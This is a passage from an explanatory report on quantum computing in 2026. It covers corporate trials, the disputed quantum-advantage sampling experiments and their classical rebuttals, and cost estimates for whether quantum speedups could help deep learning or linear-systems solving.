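A company uses a quantum computer in *production* when its regular business relies on the results. In a *trial*, it runs a problem that it could also solve by other means, to learn how the machine performs. The best-documented projects with large firms are trials. When Quantinuum's Helios computer went on sale in November 2025, a release distributed by the AAP news agency described the drug company Amgen as "exploring" a combination of quantum computing and machine learning. In its second-quarter results, Quantinuum (2026) reported a project with NVIDIA and a large pharmaceutical company on how quantum simulation could "potentially" improve predictions of molecular properties.

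The bank JPMorganChase has published much more detail. Perlin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms*, describe runs by the bank and Quantinuum on up to 12 logical qubits in the Steane code. One task was to choose which assets to include in a portfolio to best balance expected return against risk, which the team calculated from past share prices. Another was to find sequences of +1 and −1 that overlap as little as possible with shifted copies of themselves, a problem from communications engineering.

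For both tasks, the team used the *quantum approximate optimisation algorithm* (QAOA). Each qubit represents one yes-or-no decision, so a superposition can contain every combination of decisions. The circuit alternates between two operations, much as Grover's algorithm does. One rotates the amplitude of each combination by an angle that depends on its cost, and the other mixes the amplitudes. With well-chosen angles, a measurement is more likely than a random guess to give a low-cost combination.

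The largest run used 97 physical qubits and 2,132 two-qubit operations, and it did better than random guessing. But its problem involved only 12 yes-or-no decisions, which have 4,096 combinations, and an ordinary laptop can check those almost instantly. Perlin and colleagues estimate that the sequence problem becomes too hard to solve exactly on classical computers at around 100 decisions.

The experiment was more informative about error correction. Circuits with up to eight logical qubits and nine T gates performed about as well as the same circuits without encoding, so the correction roughly made up for the errors that its extra operations introduced. Letting the machine retry failed preparations of auxiliary states reduced the share of discarded runs to almost zero without harming the results. Each component could tolerate a single error, but the team did not insert enough rounds of correction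 to protect the whole computation. Such a circuit would need many more logical qubits, and an advantage over the classical methods banks already use, before it could help a bank choose investments.

### Random circuits and the precedent of 2019

Since useful problems are still out of reach, researchers have looked for any well-defined task that a quantum computer does better than a classical one. The usual choice is *random circuit sampling*, whose output has no use beyond the test itself. The quantum computer runs a circuit of randomly chosen operations many times and returns a string of 0s and 1s each time. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with the right frequencies.

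To score the samples, a classical computer calculates how likely an error-free circuit would be to return each string. The usual score, called *linear cross-entropy*, is about 1 for a perfect sampler and about 0 for random guessing. Calculating these probabilities is infeasible for the hardest circuits, so the experimenters estimate the score from smaller or simpler ones.

In 2019 Google announced that a 53-qubit chip had completed a sampling task in 200 seconds, and estimated that the best classical method would take 10,000 years. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes how classical methods then improved. Other researchers soon estimated that a supercomputer could do the task in about two and a half days. Later programs did it in days on a small cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), then in hours, then minutes.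 One finally produced better samples than Google's chip in less time. The 10,000-year estimate had applied to one algorithm, and better algorithms made it obsolete.

In 2023, IBM claimed an advantage for a 127-qubit simulation of magnetic behaviour because the classical methods it had tried failed. *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of classical simulation techniques, describes how a classical method that copied the chip's layout soon gave more accurate results in less time.

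### IBM's announcement and its built-in checks

On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a sampling experiment with 70 qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. It took about 15 minutes. IBM's research director, Jay Gambetta, said, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era." The experiment was meant to solve the checking problem by measuring the quality of the hard computation without simulating it classically.

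The quality measure is *fidelity*, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how closely the machine's state matches the ideal one. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) obtains a lower limit for it in four steps. The numbers below come from a 64-qubit circuit that the team later used in place of the announced one.

1. **Start with an easy circuit.** The team builds a random circuit from Clifford gates alone, which a classical computer can simulate. For the ideal final state of such a circuit, theory gives a long list of joint measurements with known results. The team picked 80 of these at random and ran each 250,000 times. The average agreement with the predicted results gives the fidelity.
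2. **Add checks.** Twelve additional qubits test relations between the others that hold at every run unless a fault occurs. They catch 93% of single faults. The team discards every run in which a check fails, which left only about one run in 2,600. Among these, the fidelity was 0.38, 131 times higher than without the checks.
3. **Make the circuit hard.** The team inserts T gates, which classical simulators handle badly, but only at places where they leave every check unchanged. On IBM's chips a T gate is a change in the timing of later control pulses, so it adds practically no noise. The checks failed equally often before and after the team inserted 314 T gates.
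4. **Carry the fidelity over.** The hard circuit should then suffer the same faults as the easy one. A few faults that happen to do no damage in the easy circuit could become harmful in the hard one, and simulations put the resulting loss at 0.010 at most. After allowing for statistical error, the fidelity of the hard circuit is at least 0.349 with 95% confidence.

This is a stronger test than an estimate from smaller circuits, but it depends on assumptions about the machine's noise. A customer who received only the strings could not check them this way. The method also relies on discarding runs, so it cannot support long computations. The qubits that IBM called logical had protection against undetected errors but no repeated error correction.

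### The classical replies

The experimenters published their circuits and samples on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public website where other groups can try to match them. The replies concern four related circuits:

| Circuit | Quantum run | Fidelity of the quantum run | Classical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Undoped*: 70 qubits in a line, no T gates, unusual final measurement | 1,726 samples in 1,950 seconds | 0.37 | Exact sampling, 1,726 samples in 1,265 seconds on 8 GPUs |
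| *Announced* on 30 July: 70 qubits in a line, 468 T gates | 2,051 samples in 966 seconds | at least 0.284 | Probabilities of all 2,051 samples in 37 minutes on 256 GPUs |
| *Ring*: 64 qubits in a ring, 314 T gates | 1,389 samples in 870 seconds | at least 0.349 | 1,389 samples with fidelity of at least 0.908 in 864 seconds on 8 GPUs |
| *Revised ring*: 64 qubits, 35 T gates in the first half | posted in response to the result above | at least 0.162 | Out of reach of the methods used for the other three |

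Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) replied to the announced circuit within weeks, in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. Their method works along the line of qubits from one end to the other, whereas a direct simulation would follow 2^70 amplitudes from the start of the circuit to its end. The circuit has 70 layers of two-qubit operations, and any two neighbours interact in only every other layer, so at each point on the line 35 operations connect the qubits already processed with the rest. Each connection can take two values, so the program has to store 2^35 numbers, which fit into the memory of eight GPUs.

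This calculation gave the exact probabilities of IBM's samples but did not draw new samples. Manabe and colleagues estimated that the computing work for sampling at IBM's level of fidelity would take the same 256 GPUs about 10.6 minutes. Sampling from the announced circuit was therefore practical on classical computers. However, the exact probabilities also gave an independent fidelity estimate of 0.35 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.40), which confirmed that IBM's machine had worked as well as the built-in checks indicated.

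Martiel and colleagues then closed the line into a ring. A sweep around a ring has two open ends instead of one, so the number of connections roughly doubles and the method of Manabe and colleagues becomes impractical. In November, Qiu and colleagues sampled this ring circuit and the older undoped one, each with a different method, but they did not sample the announced circuit.

Qiu and colleagues found a way to sample from the undoped circuit classically by using its high entanglement, which had seemed to make it hard to simulate. The experimenters had estimated classical run times of up to 10^25 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. The new method divides the 70 qubits into two halves that are as strongly entangled as possible. Each half, taken alone, then gives completely random bits, just as each qubit of an entangled pair is equally likely to read 0 or 1. The program can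 therefore pick the bits of one half at random. It then calculates the 2^35 amplitudes of the other half for those bits and uses them to draw the remaining bits. Apart from rounding errors, these samples follow the ideal distribution exactly.

This shortcut fails when there are T gates inside the circuit. For the ring circuit, the program picks the first 44 bits at random, calculates the amplitudes of all 2^20 (about a million) possible endings, and draws one with the correct probability. This is an approximation, because some 44-bit beginnings are slightly more likely than others. To measure the resulting loss of fidelity, the team selected 64 of the 1,389 samples before the run and recalculated them with higher precision. Based on these audits, the fidelity is at least 0.908 with 95% confidence. The true value is probably higher, because with 64 audits even a perfect sampler's lower bound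 could not exceed 0.911.

The two fidelity limits for the ring circuit come from different kinds of evidence, but both restrict how far the samples can be from ideal ones. The classical samples also had the higher cross-entropy score, 1.009 compared with 0.390 for the quantum computer's samples, and both scores were calculated the same way.

### Why the checks made the circuits easier

A check can detect faults only if the circuit passes on their effects in a predictable way. Each check spreads over more and more qubits as it is traced backwards from the end of the circuit. After a few layers, nearly every place in the circuit is covered by several checks, and a T gate there would disturb at least one of them. The places where T gates are permitted are mostly near the end, where the checks have not yet spread. In the ring circuit, 278 of the 314 T gates are in the last ten of 73 layers, and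 only one is in the first 50.

Late T gates do little to slow down a classical program, because few operations remain that could spread their effects to other qubits. The total of 314 T gates therefore made the circuit look much harder than it was. Qiu and colleagues tested this explanation by moving some of the T gates to random places in the first half of the circuit, regardless of the checks. The memory their program needed doubled with every two or three gates they moved, and six early T gates were enough to exceed their hardware's capacity.

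The undoped circuit has a related weakness. The Clifford structure that lets the experimenters measure the fidelity directly also makes half of the output bits uniformly random.

Checking and difficulty do not always conflict. Qiu and colleagues constructed circuits that have many permitted places for T gates and lose no certified fidelity. Their program for undoped circuits would need 8 tebibytes of memory for a single sample at 80 qubits and 256 tebibytes at 90 qubits, so moderately larger experiments could be beyond its reach if their fidelity stayed high enough.

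Within a week of the classical result, IBM's team posted the revised ring circuit, which has 35 T gates in its first half. It uses seven checks instead of twelve, and its certified fidelity is less than half the original's. Qiu and colleagues cannot sample it, and it is not known whether another classical method can. The revised ring is therefore the strongest remaining candidate for quantum advantage from this series of experiments.

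### The other claims of 2026

IBM presented two more claims on 30 July, both about simulating materials. In one, described by IBM (2026), IBM and the Finnish-founded company Algorithmiq used a quantum computer to simulate how information spreads through an irregular material. Several classical methods gave conflicting answers. To show that the quantum result was reliable, the team deliberately changed the noise and repeated the experiment on several IBM processors, and the results remained stable. The problem had been public for eight months, and IBM reported that no classical method had handled all of its cases reliably. In May, the table in Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* listed a 49-qubit run of this kind without error bounds, although the tracker's rules required them.

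The other claim, made with the Israeli company Qedma, concerns a magnetic material under regular pulses. IBM (2026) reported that oscillations persisted in systems of up to 74 qubits. Classical methods gave conflicting results at this size, even on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team compared its error-mitigated results with classical results on smaller cases and ran tests on Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines, which have different sources of error.

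IBM regarded both claims as unbeaten at the time of the announcement. The evidence that these problems are hard for classical computers is weaker than for the sampling experiment, which is supported by a mathematical argument that circuits of its type become hard to simulate as they grow. The commentary site PostQuantum noted that each of the three papers had a different standard of evidence and questioned whether they justified declaring an era. Disagreement among classical methods shows that most of them are wrong, but a better one may still exist, as it did for IBM's 127-qubit experiment. The two experiments are still closer to practical use than sampling random strings, because their results are predictions of physical quantities that other machines can check.

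In September, the San Francisco company BlueQubit returned to ordinary random circuits. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports collecting a million samples in 22 seconds, using 78 qubits of an IBM chip that is available through the cloud. The team estimates that the American supercomputer Frontier would need at least 1,200 years for the same task, even with unlimited memory.

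The fidelity was only about 0.00018, which means that roughly speaking, fewer than 200 of the million samples carry the correct signal and the rest are noise. Nobody can check this figure directly, because calculating the ideal probability of a single sample would take Frontier about 1,500 years. Sedrakyan and colleagues estimated the fidelity by cutting the circuit into smaller pieces and by running a similar circuit forwards and then backwards, and the two results agreed. They maintained their claim in a revision of 1 December, but they describe the run-time estimates as specific to known algorithms, a limitation that also applied to the 2019 estimate of 10,000 years.

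### Five stages from algorithm to use

A convincing advantage on a sampling task would still be far from a product. *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (Babbush, King and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google's quantum team, divides the path to a product into five stages. Work does not always go through the stages in order. Shor's algorithm, for example, covered the first three at once.

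| Stage | Task | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Discover a quantum algorithm in an abstract setting | Grover's search, QAOA |
| II | Find concrete cases in which it should beat the best classical methods | The material simulations by Qedma and Algorithmiq are candidates |
| III | Connect the advantage to a real problem, with all practical costs included | Factoring for codebreaking, simulations for battery and drug design |
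| IV | Calculate and reduce the number of qubits and operations required | Estimates for chemistry and for breaking RSA encryption |
| V | Put the solution into regular use | Certified random numbers come closest |

Babbush and colleagues exclude random circuit sampling from the path to useful applications. They argue that if nobody can efficiently check how good an output is, nobody can measure its practical benefit, and an easily produced imitation would do just as well. At a minimum, a second quantum computer should be able to confirm the answer. IBM's checks do not meet this condition because they certify the state inside one particular machine. The material simulations could meet it, and Qedma's tests on a second type of hardware are a step towards that. To reach Stage III, the simulations still need to address a specific material about which someone needs the answer.

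In their portfolio experiment, Perlin and colleagues applied a Stage I algorithm to a real type of problem, but at a size where no advantage is possible. Most other company trials also start from a business problem and look for a quantum method to fit it. Babbush and colleagues think this approach rarely works, because the known large speedups have strict conditions that few commercial problems meet. They recommend starting from an algorithm with a clear advantage and then looking for problems with the right mathematical structure, and they suggest using generative AI for this search.

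An application must outperform its classical competitors to reach Stage V, so having paying customers is not enough. At the end of 2025, Babbush and colleagues knew of no application with a conclusive advantage on a problem of real-world consequence. The closest was generating random numbers with evidence that they came from a quantum process and had not been prepared in advance. Such numbers could be useful in cryptography or public lotteries, but their impact so far has been limited.

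## When a quantum speedup would pay off for neural networks

Today's quantum computers are too small and error-prone to run a useful part of a large neural network, so researchers have to calculate whether better ones would speed it up. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues published the broadest set of such calculations for deep learning. They concluded that, without a breakthrough, quantum computers will probably not have a meaningful effect on deep learning in the next decade or two. Other groups have used very different assumptions, and most of their results agree for the operations that account for most of a language model's computation.

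### Three conditions and an overhead of 10^13

The model builds on a framework from Choi, Moses and Thompson (2023), in *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare*, which compares a quantum computer with a classical one that costs the same. Gundlach and colleagues expect a quantum computer to help with a task only if three conditions hold:

1. The task is larger than the *advantage threshold*, the size at which the saving in steps makes up for the slower steps.
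2. It fits on the available logical qubits. This is a mild condition for the tasks in question, because the number of qubits grows only with the logarithm of the size. Numbering 10^26 items takes 87 qubits.
3. It finishes within a month, or within about a year for a complete training run.

The threshold depends on the *overhead*, the number of operations a classical computer can complete in the time and for the money a quantum computer needs for one. The estimated overhead is 10^13, the product of three factors. Operations on a superconducting quantum chip are about 10^3 times slower than on a classical chip, error correction slows them by another factor of 10^2, and a dollar buys about 10^8 times more parallel computing on graphics processors (GPUs) than on quantum hardware.

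Cloud prices give the same figure. IBM charged $1.60 per second for a 27-qubit processor that ran about 2 million operations per second. After the hundredfold slowdown, a dollar buys roughly 10^4 error-corrected operations in sequence, or 10^5 if several qubits work at once. An NVIDIA H100 GPU does about 2 × 10^15 operations per second and rents for $2 to $4 an hour, so a dollar buys more than 10^18 operations.

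Some of these inputs favor the quantum computer. A chip with 27 physical qubits is too small to encode even one logical qubit reliable enough for a long computation. The assumed speed of 20,000 error-corrected operations per second is about 4,000 times the 4.9 per second that Proctor and colleagues measured on Helios, although a superconducting machine should be faster than Helios. The model also treats one quantum operation as equal to one arithmetic operation on a GPU, but Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) calculate in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* that multiplying two 10-bit numbers takes 200 quantum operations in sequence.

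### The square-root case

Grover's algorithm searches N items in about √N steps, while a classical search takes about N. If each quantum step uses as many resources as 10^13 classical steps, the two searches use equal resources when 10^13 × √N = N, which gives N = 10^26. Grover's algorithm uses fewer resources only for searches larger than that.

At that size, the quantum computer has to run 10^13 steps one after another, which would take about 16 years at 20,000 steps per second. In a month it could run only 5 × 10^10 steps, enough to search roughly 3 × 10^21 items, and a classical computer is still cheaper for a search of that size. With the hardware the model assumes for today, no search satisfies all three conditions.

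Faster quantum operations narrow this gap by lowering the threshold and allowing more steps in a month. If they became 14 times faster relative to classical ones, the threshold would fall to about 5 × 10^23 and the search would take just under a month. That threshold is close to the 10^24 that Gundlach and colleagues give for hyperparameter search. Their forecasts let the overhead change with hardware trends, whereas the 10^26 threshold assumes the present overhead. For action selection, they say only that the size must exceed 10^20, which corresponds to an overhead of 10^10.

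The table applies the present overhead to the main operations in deep learning. The step counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Task | What the quantum algorithm returns | Quantum steps | Classical steps | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two N-by-N matrices | All entries of the product, with error ε | N^2/ε | N^3 | N = 10^13/ε |
| Attention over N tokens, with k important links per token | A sparse approximation of the attention matrix | N^1.5 × √k × d | N^2 × d | N = 10^26 × k |
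| Hyperparameter search | The best of N settings | √N | N | N = 10^26 |
| Action selection | The best of N actions | √N | N | N = 10^26 |
| One second-order training step for N weights | N new weights | at least N | about N per token with ordinary training | none |

In the row for attention, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.

### Matrix multiplication

Even if the error term ε is ignored, matrices must be 10^13 entries wide before the quantum method pays off. At the width of Llama 3 405B, 16,384 entries, the quantum product would cost about 600 million times as much as the classical one, because the overhead far outweighs the saving in steps. Its 270 million steps would take 3.7 hours, while a single H100 does the same multiplication in about a hundredth of a second or less.

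Larger matrices do not help because they would exceed the time limit. A product 10^13 entries wide has 10^26 entries, and at 20,000 steps per second the quantum computer would need more than 10,000 times the age of the universe to calculate them. An error of 1% raises the threshold width by another factor of 100. Classical methods with fewer steps also raise it, to about 10^35 for the N^2.37 methods that Gundlach and colleagues list and to 10^52 for an exponent of 2.25, which OpenAI has since proved to be the lowest possible.

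Quantum methods do better when the matrix product has few nonzero entries. For N-by-N matrices, the number of steps can then fall to about N^(5/3), which lowers the threshold to around 6 billion. But neural networks mostly need the full product, and most of its entries are not zero.

Gundlach and colleagues also examined a proposal that estimates the weighted sum going into each neuron instead of calculating it exactly. When the trained network runs, the computation required grows with the number of neurons instead of the number of connections. In a network like Llama 3, this reduces the computation by a factor of at most 16,384. During training, the computation also grows with the product of the number of training steps and the number of samples, raised to the power of 1.5. Once that product exceeds about 270 million, the extra computation cancels the saving even without any hardware overhead.

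### Attention

For a text of N tokens, attention produces an N-by-N matrix of weights, most of which are often close to zero. *A Survey of Quantum Transformers* (2025) describes an algorithm by Gao and colleagues that uses Grover's search to find the k entries in each row that exceed a cutoff. A classical computer then builds an approximate attention matrix from these entries. The algorithm assumes that k is much smaller than N and that the quantum computer can look up the tokens' data efficiently.

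The quantum step saves a factor of √(N/k). For a text of a million tokens (N) with 100 important links per token (k), the saving is a factor of 100, far less than the overhead of 10^13. Even with one link per token, the text would need 10^26 tokens for the saving to match the overhead, about 10^13 times as many as the training set of a large language model in 2025.

Classical programs can also exploit the many small weights. *SpargeAttention* (2025) presents a method that averages blocks of neighbouring tokens, compares the averages and skips pairs of blocks whose predicted weights are small. The method works on existing models without retraining. The quantum algorithm therefore has to compete with programs that no longer calculate all N^2 entries.

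### Searching for settings and actions

*Hyperparameters* are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the number of layers or the size of each weight change. A variant of Grover's algorithm can find the best of N settings with about √N evaluations. The largest hyperparameter search that Gundlach and colleagues knew of in deep learning compared several hundred settings. The quantum algorithm also needs the same settings to give the same result every time, because random variation can destroy the speedup. Searching N² starting points, which takes the quantum algorithm about N evaluations, must also work better than improving N of them by ordinary training.

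The time limit is a bigger obstacle than the formula suggests, because each evaluation is counted in the model as a single step but is actually a training run. A search through 10^24 settings needs 10^12 evaluations in sequence. For the search to finish in a month, each training run would have to take less than three millionths of a second.

Gundlach and colleagues saw some hope in using Grover's search to find the weights of networks in which each weight has only two possible values. A network with n such weights has 2^n possible combinations, so even small networks reach the threshold. With the model's present figures, the quantum computer has an advantage from 87 weights, but a month of running time is enough for only 71. Every two additional weights double the quantum running time, which rules out networks the size of the language model DeepSeek-V3, with its roughly 685 billion parameters.

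In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error and often has to choose the action with the highest estimated value. Quantum search finds the best of N actions after about √N evaluations. A language model usually chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 10^5, far below 10^20. Because it has to choose again for every token, a month-long search would be useless even if it were cheaper than the classical one.

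Bitcoin mining is a more favourable case for Grover's algorithm, because miners search an enormous number of candidates with a short, fixed function and need no stored data. Even so, *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) reports that classical hardware is faster and costs less.

### Second-order training

Ordinary training uses the slope of the error to decide how to change each weight. *Second-order* methods, such as Newton's method, also use the curvature, so they may need fewer steps. For N weights, the curvature is an N-by-N matrix that the method has to invert. For Llama 3 405B, this matrix would have more than 10^23 entries, which makes exact inversion impractical on classical computers.

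Quantum linear algebra might exponentially speed up the matrix inversion in a Newton step, but reading in the data and reading out the network's N new weights would still take at least about N operations. Ordinary training takes about N operations per token. With a quantum overhead of 10^13 per operation, one Newton step would therefore take about as many resources as a classical pass through 10^13 tokens, which is a whole training set. No one has proved that a few Newton steps could replace a complete training run.

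### A 2026 estimate for a complete training method

In 2024, Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method that rewrites a series of training steps as one huge system of linear equations, whose unknowns include the weights at every step. A quantum computer could solve this system, and the number of operations it needs would grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. The amplitudes of the resulting quantum state would encode the solution.

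*Quantum Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, recommends judging such proposals by the total resources they require, including those for data loading, measurement and any repeated classical work. In *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026) assessed much of this for Liu's method. They considered 100 training steps of an image-recognition network and assumed that only 100 of the resulting weight changes are nonzero.

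| What the comparison includes | Break-even number of weights | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations only | about 1,000 | about 30 years |
| Loading and reading out as well | about 10^6 | about 300 billion years |
| The complete method against ordinary training | about 10^21 | more than 3 trillion years |

The jump between the first two rows comes from reading out the result. Each measurement destroys the encoded solution, so the quantum computer has to solve the equations again before the next one. The number of repetitions grows with the cube of the number of nonzero values, and reading out 100 values with an error of 1% takes about 10^10 repetitions. If a tenth of all weights are nonzero, the quantum method never matches the speed of a classical computer once readout is included.

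The last row compares the quantum method with ordinary training, which takes much less computation than solving the equations classically. The quantum method also needs a classical computer to calculate the slope of the error for every weight once, to set up the equations. Ordinary training does this 100 times for the same 100 steps. By Wolf and colleagues' formulas, the quantum method can therefore be at most about 100 times faster, however large the network is.

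These results are striking because they assume little overhead. Wolf and colleagues assumed the classical computer performs only 10^9 operations per second and the quantum computer 10^8, so each quantum operation takes ten times as long. The method fails because of the work around the quantum step, which the factor of 10^13 does not cover. The method also requires a training process in which small errors die out, which typical neural networks lack without special preparation.

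Wolf and colleagues note that their times are for a single classical processor and that parallel computing could shorten them drastically. But if only the classical side becomes faster, the quantum readout takes as long as before, and by their formulas the break-even time stays about the same while an even larger network is needed to break even. The break-even time falls only if many quantum computers, or many parts of one, also share the work, which nobody has demonstrated for this kind of algorithm.

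### How much the answer depends on the overhead

The threshold for matrix multiplication is proportional to the overhead, and the threshold for search is proportional to the square of the overhead. The table gives both thresholds for a range of overheads, along with the threshold for attention with 100 important links per token.

| Overhead | Items to search | Matrix width | Tokens in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
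| 10^4 | 10^8 | 10^4 | 10^10 |
| 10^5 | 10^10 | 10^5 | 10^12 |
| 10^6 | 10^12 | 10^6 | 10^14 |
| 10^8 | 10^16 | 10^8 | 10^18 |
| 10^10 | 10^20 | 10^10 | 10^22 |
| 10^13 | 10^26 | 10^13 | 10^28 |

Choi and colleagues used 10^6 as their main estimate, 10^4 as the optimistic case and 10^8 as the pessimistic case. Their per-dollar comparison gave up to 10^8 because they used an ordinary server processor. A GPU gives about 10^4 times more operations per dollar, and Gundlach and colleagues also assumed about ten times fewer parallel quantum operations.

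Only at the overhead in the first row, 10^4, would a quantum computer have an advantage in any of the operations. It would have a 1.6-fold advantage in multiplying matrices of Llama 3's width, ignoring the error term and data loading. The conclusion about matrix multiplication would still hold if the overhead were overestimated by eight orders of magnitude, but not by nine. The conclusions about hyperparameters and attention hold for every overhead in the table.

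### Whether to count parallelism per dollar

The factor of 10^8 for parallel computing is the easiest part of the estimate to dispute, because cloud prices for scarce experimental machines are a poor guide to the price of a mass-produced one. Without this factor, the overhead is 10^5, and the quantum speedup for matrix multiplication would become worthwhile at a width of 100,000, about six times that of Llama 3. However, this comparison limits the classical computer to one operation at a time, and a neural network's computations are easy to split among many processors.

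Quantum search gains less from additional machines than classical search does. A thousand classical processors can each search a thousandth of a list of N items and finish 1,000 times faster than one. A thousand quantum computers can divide the list the same way, but each needs √(N/1000) steps, so they finish only about 32 times faster than one. A fair comparison therefore has to account for classical parallelism, even if today's prices are the wrong way to measure it.

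Hoefler and colleagues compared the speeds, rather than the prices, of one GPU-class chip and a hypothetical quantum computer. The quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits, 50 times as many as IBM plans for 2029, and each operation takes 10 microseconds. A multiplication needs 200 operations in sequence and uses about 470 logical qubits, most of them to prepare auxiliary states. The machine can therefore run 21 multiplications at once and complete about 10,500 per second. The chip completes 195 trillion per second, about 2 × 10^10 times as many. For a quadratic speedup to overcome this gap within two weeks, each evaluation could contain at most 0.2 multiplications.

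The gap shrinks by a factor of about 100,000 if every classical operation has to wait for the previous one. Hoefler and colleagues call this case extremely unrealistic, and it does not describe matrix multiplication. *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles* (2026) similarly finds that, for a fixed error, a particular type of quantum network layer keeps its advantage only while the number of classical processors grows more slowly than the layer's width divided by the logarithm of that width.

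### What faster machines or new algorithms would change

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, give a formula for the break-even time:

T = t_Q × (S × t_Q / t_C)^(1/(d−1))

Here t_Q and t_C are the times for one quantum and one classical evaluation, S is the speedup from classical parallelism, and d is the degree of the quantum speedup, with d = 2 for a quadratic one. Their main example is an optimisation problem with 512 variables, for which t_Q is 0.44 seconds and t_C is 7 billionths of a second:

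| Speedup | Break-even time, one classical processor | Break-even time, S = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 4.9 hours |

The time a quadratic speedup needs to pay off falls with the square of the quantum computer's speed. With S = 1,000, making operations 100 times faster would cut that time from 880 years to 32 days. Much faster hardware could make some searches worthwhile, although Babbush and colleagues expected that a thousandfold gain would need a significant breakthrough.

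Better error correction also increases speed. In Gundlach and colleagues' model, the overhead scales with the 1.5th power of the number of physical qubits per logical qubit. Going from the 5,200 extrapolated for Willow to the 433 for Helios would therefore cut the overhead about 42-fold. However, Helios ran some 66,000 times slower than Willow in the benchmark by Proctor and colleagues. When Gundlach and colleagues varied their assumptions one at a time, the date for matrix multiplication nearly always stayed beyond 2050. An earlier date would require quantum operations to speed up faster than classical chips did in their best decades, though a lasting stall in GPU progress would also help. Photonic machines might be faster, but there is too little data to include them.

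Forecasts that don't limit running time can look much more optimistic. In *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator*, Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) date the first advantage in search to 2030 on IBM's roadmap. By their formula, that search would cover a few times 10^24 items. They give a date of 2025 on QuEra's roadmap but warn that this roadmap is too optimistic. That year has passed without such an advantage.

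A new algorithm could achieve larger savings only by avoiding the full matrix product or using some structure in the problem. The product of two N × N matrices has N^2 entries, so any method that returns all of them needs about N^2 steps, and Grover's algorithm is already close to the best possible for searching an unstructured list. *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (2025) proposes running several layers on a fault-tolerant quantum computer, but the weights must already be in a quantum data structure.

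*Do Quantum AIs Dream in Paths?* (2026) trains a model to use Grover's interference while it works out an answer. With nine uses of its reasoning circuit, the better of two quantum models solved 49.6% of unseen problems, compared with 12.6% for the best classical model with the same number of uses. This advantage is per use and does not account for running time or cost. A classical computer could run its own circuit many more times for the same money.

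The overhead matters least for exponential speedups. Gundlach and colleagues consider a quantum method for grouping similar data points, which developers could use to select training data. In their comparison, the quantum method takes about log N steps and the classical one takes N, so the threshold is near 5 × 10^14 data points at an overhead of 10^13. Training sets had about 10^13 tokens in 2025 and would reach that size in under six years if they doubled every year. But the method works only if the data form clear groups and the quantum computer can look up any data point almost instantly, in superposition.

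## Getting ordinary data in and answers out

Reading N numbers takes N steps, so an algorithm that takes only about log N steps cannot read them all. The exponential speedups in data analysis therefore depend on how the data get into the quantum computer and how much of the answer has to come out. For years, most proposals relied on a special quantum memory that nobody has built at a useful size. In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues showed how to do without it for some tasks. Their method saves memory but still has to read all the data.

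### The linear-systems algorithm

Many tasks in statistics and engineering require solving Ax = b, where A is a known N-by-N matrix, b is a known list of N numbers and x is the unknown list. In an electrical network, for example, A describes the resistances, b the voltages and x the currents. Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for this problem in 2009. It takes a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of b, and an oracle, which is an operation that looks up entries of A in superposition. It produces a state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries of x. For a billion unknowns, each state needs only 30 qubits.

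The algorithm uses A's *eigenvectors*, the directions in which A only stretches or shrinks a vector. The factor by which it does so is the *eigenvalue*. Dividing each component of b along these directions by its eigenvalue gives x. The quantum computer does this for all components together:

1. It lets the state for b evolve under a process built from A. Interference then writes each component's eigenvalue into an auxiliary register.
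2. It rotates one more auxiliary qubit so that the amplitude for reading 1 is proportional to 1 divided by the eigenvalue.
3. It reverses the first step and measures the auxiliary qubit. If the result is 1, the remaining qubits hold the state for x. Otherwise it has to start again.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5 and the components of b are 0.6 and 0.8. The solution has components 0.6 and 1.6. The rotation can only shrink amplitudes, so it produces 0.3 and 0.8, which have the same ratio. The chance of success is 0.3² + 0.8², or 73%.

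The original algorithm takes about s²κ² log N / ε steps. Here s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of A, κ is the *condition number*, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and ε is the error. A standard classical method takes about N × s × κ × log(1/ε) steps. The quantum algorithm is exponentially faster in N only under four conditions:

1. The computer can load b and look up entries of A in far fewer than N steps.
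2. A is sparse, so s is small. The weight matrices of most neural networks are not.
3. A is well-conditioned, so κ is small. If the eigenvalues range from 1 down to 1/κ, the chance of success in the last step can fall to 1/κ².
4. The user needs only a summary of x, such as the total heat in part of the network. Reading all N entries would take at least N runs.

With a billion unknowns, ten nonzero entries per row, a condition number κ of 100 and an error ε of 1%, the formulas give 3 × 10^9 quantum steps and about 5 × 10^12 classical ones. Later quantum algorithms, whose step counts grow only in proportion to κ and log(1/ε), would need about 10^5. That is more than ten million times fewer steps than the classical method, but the reduction is still far smaller than the overhead of 10^13 that Gundlach and colleagues estimate. More than 4,000 papers cite the original quantum algorithm, but Babbush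 and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no paper with a promising real-world use of it in which the speedup is more than quadratic.

### Quantum random access memory

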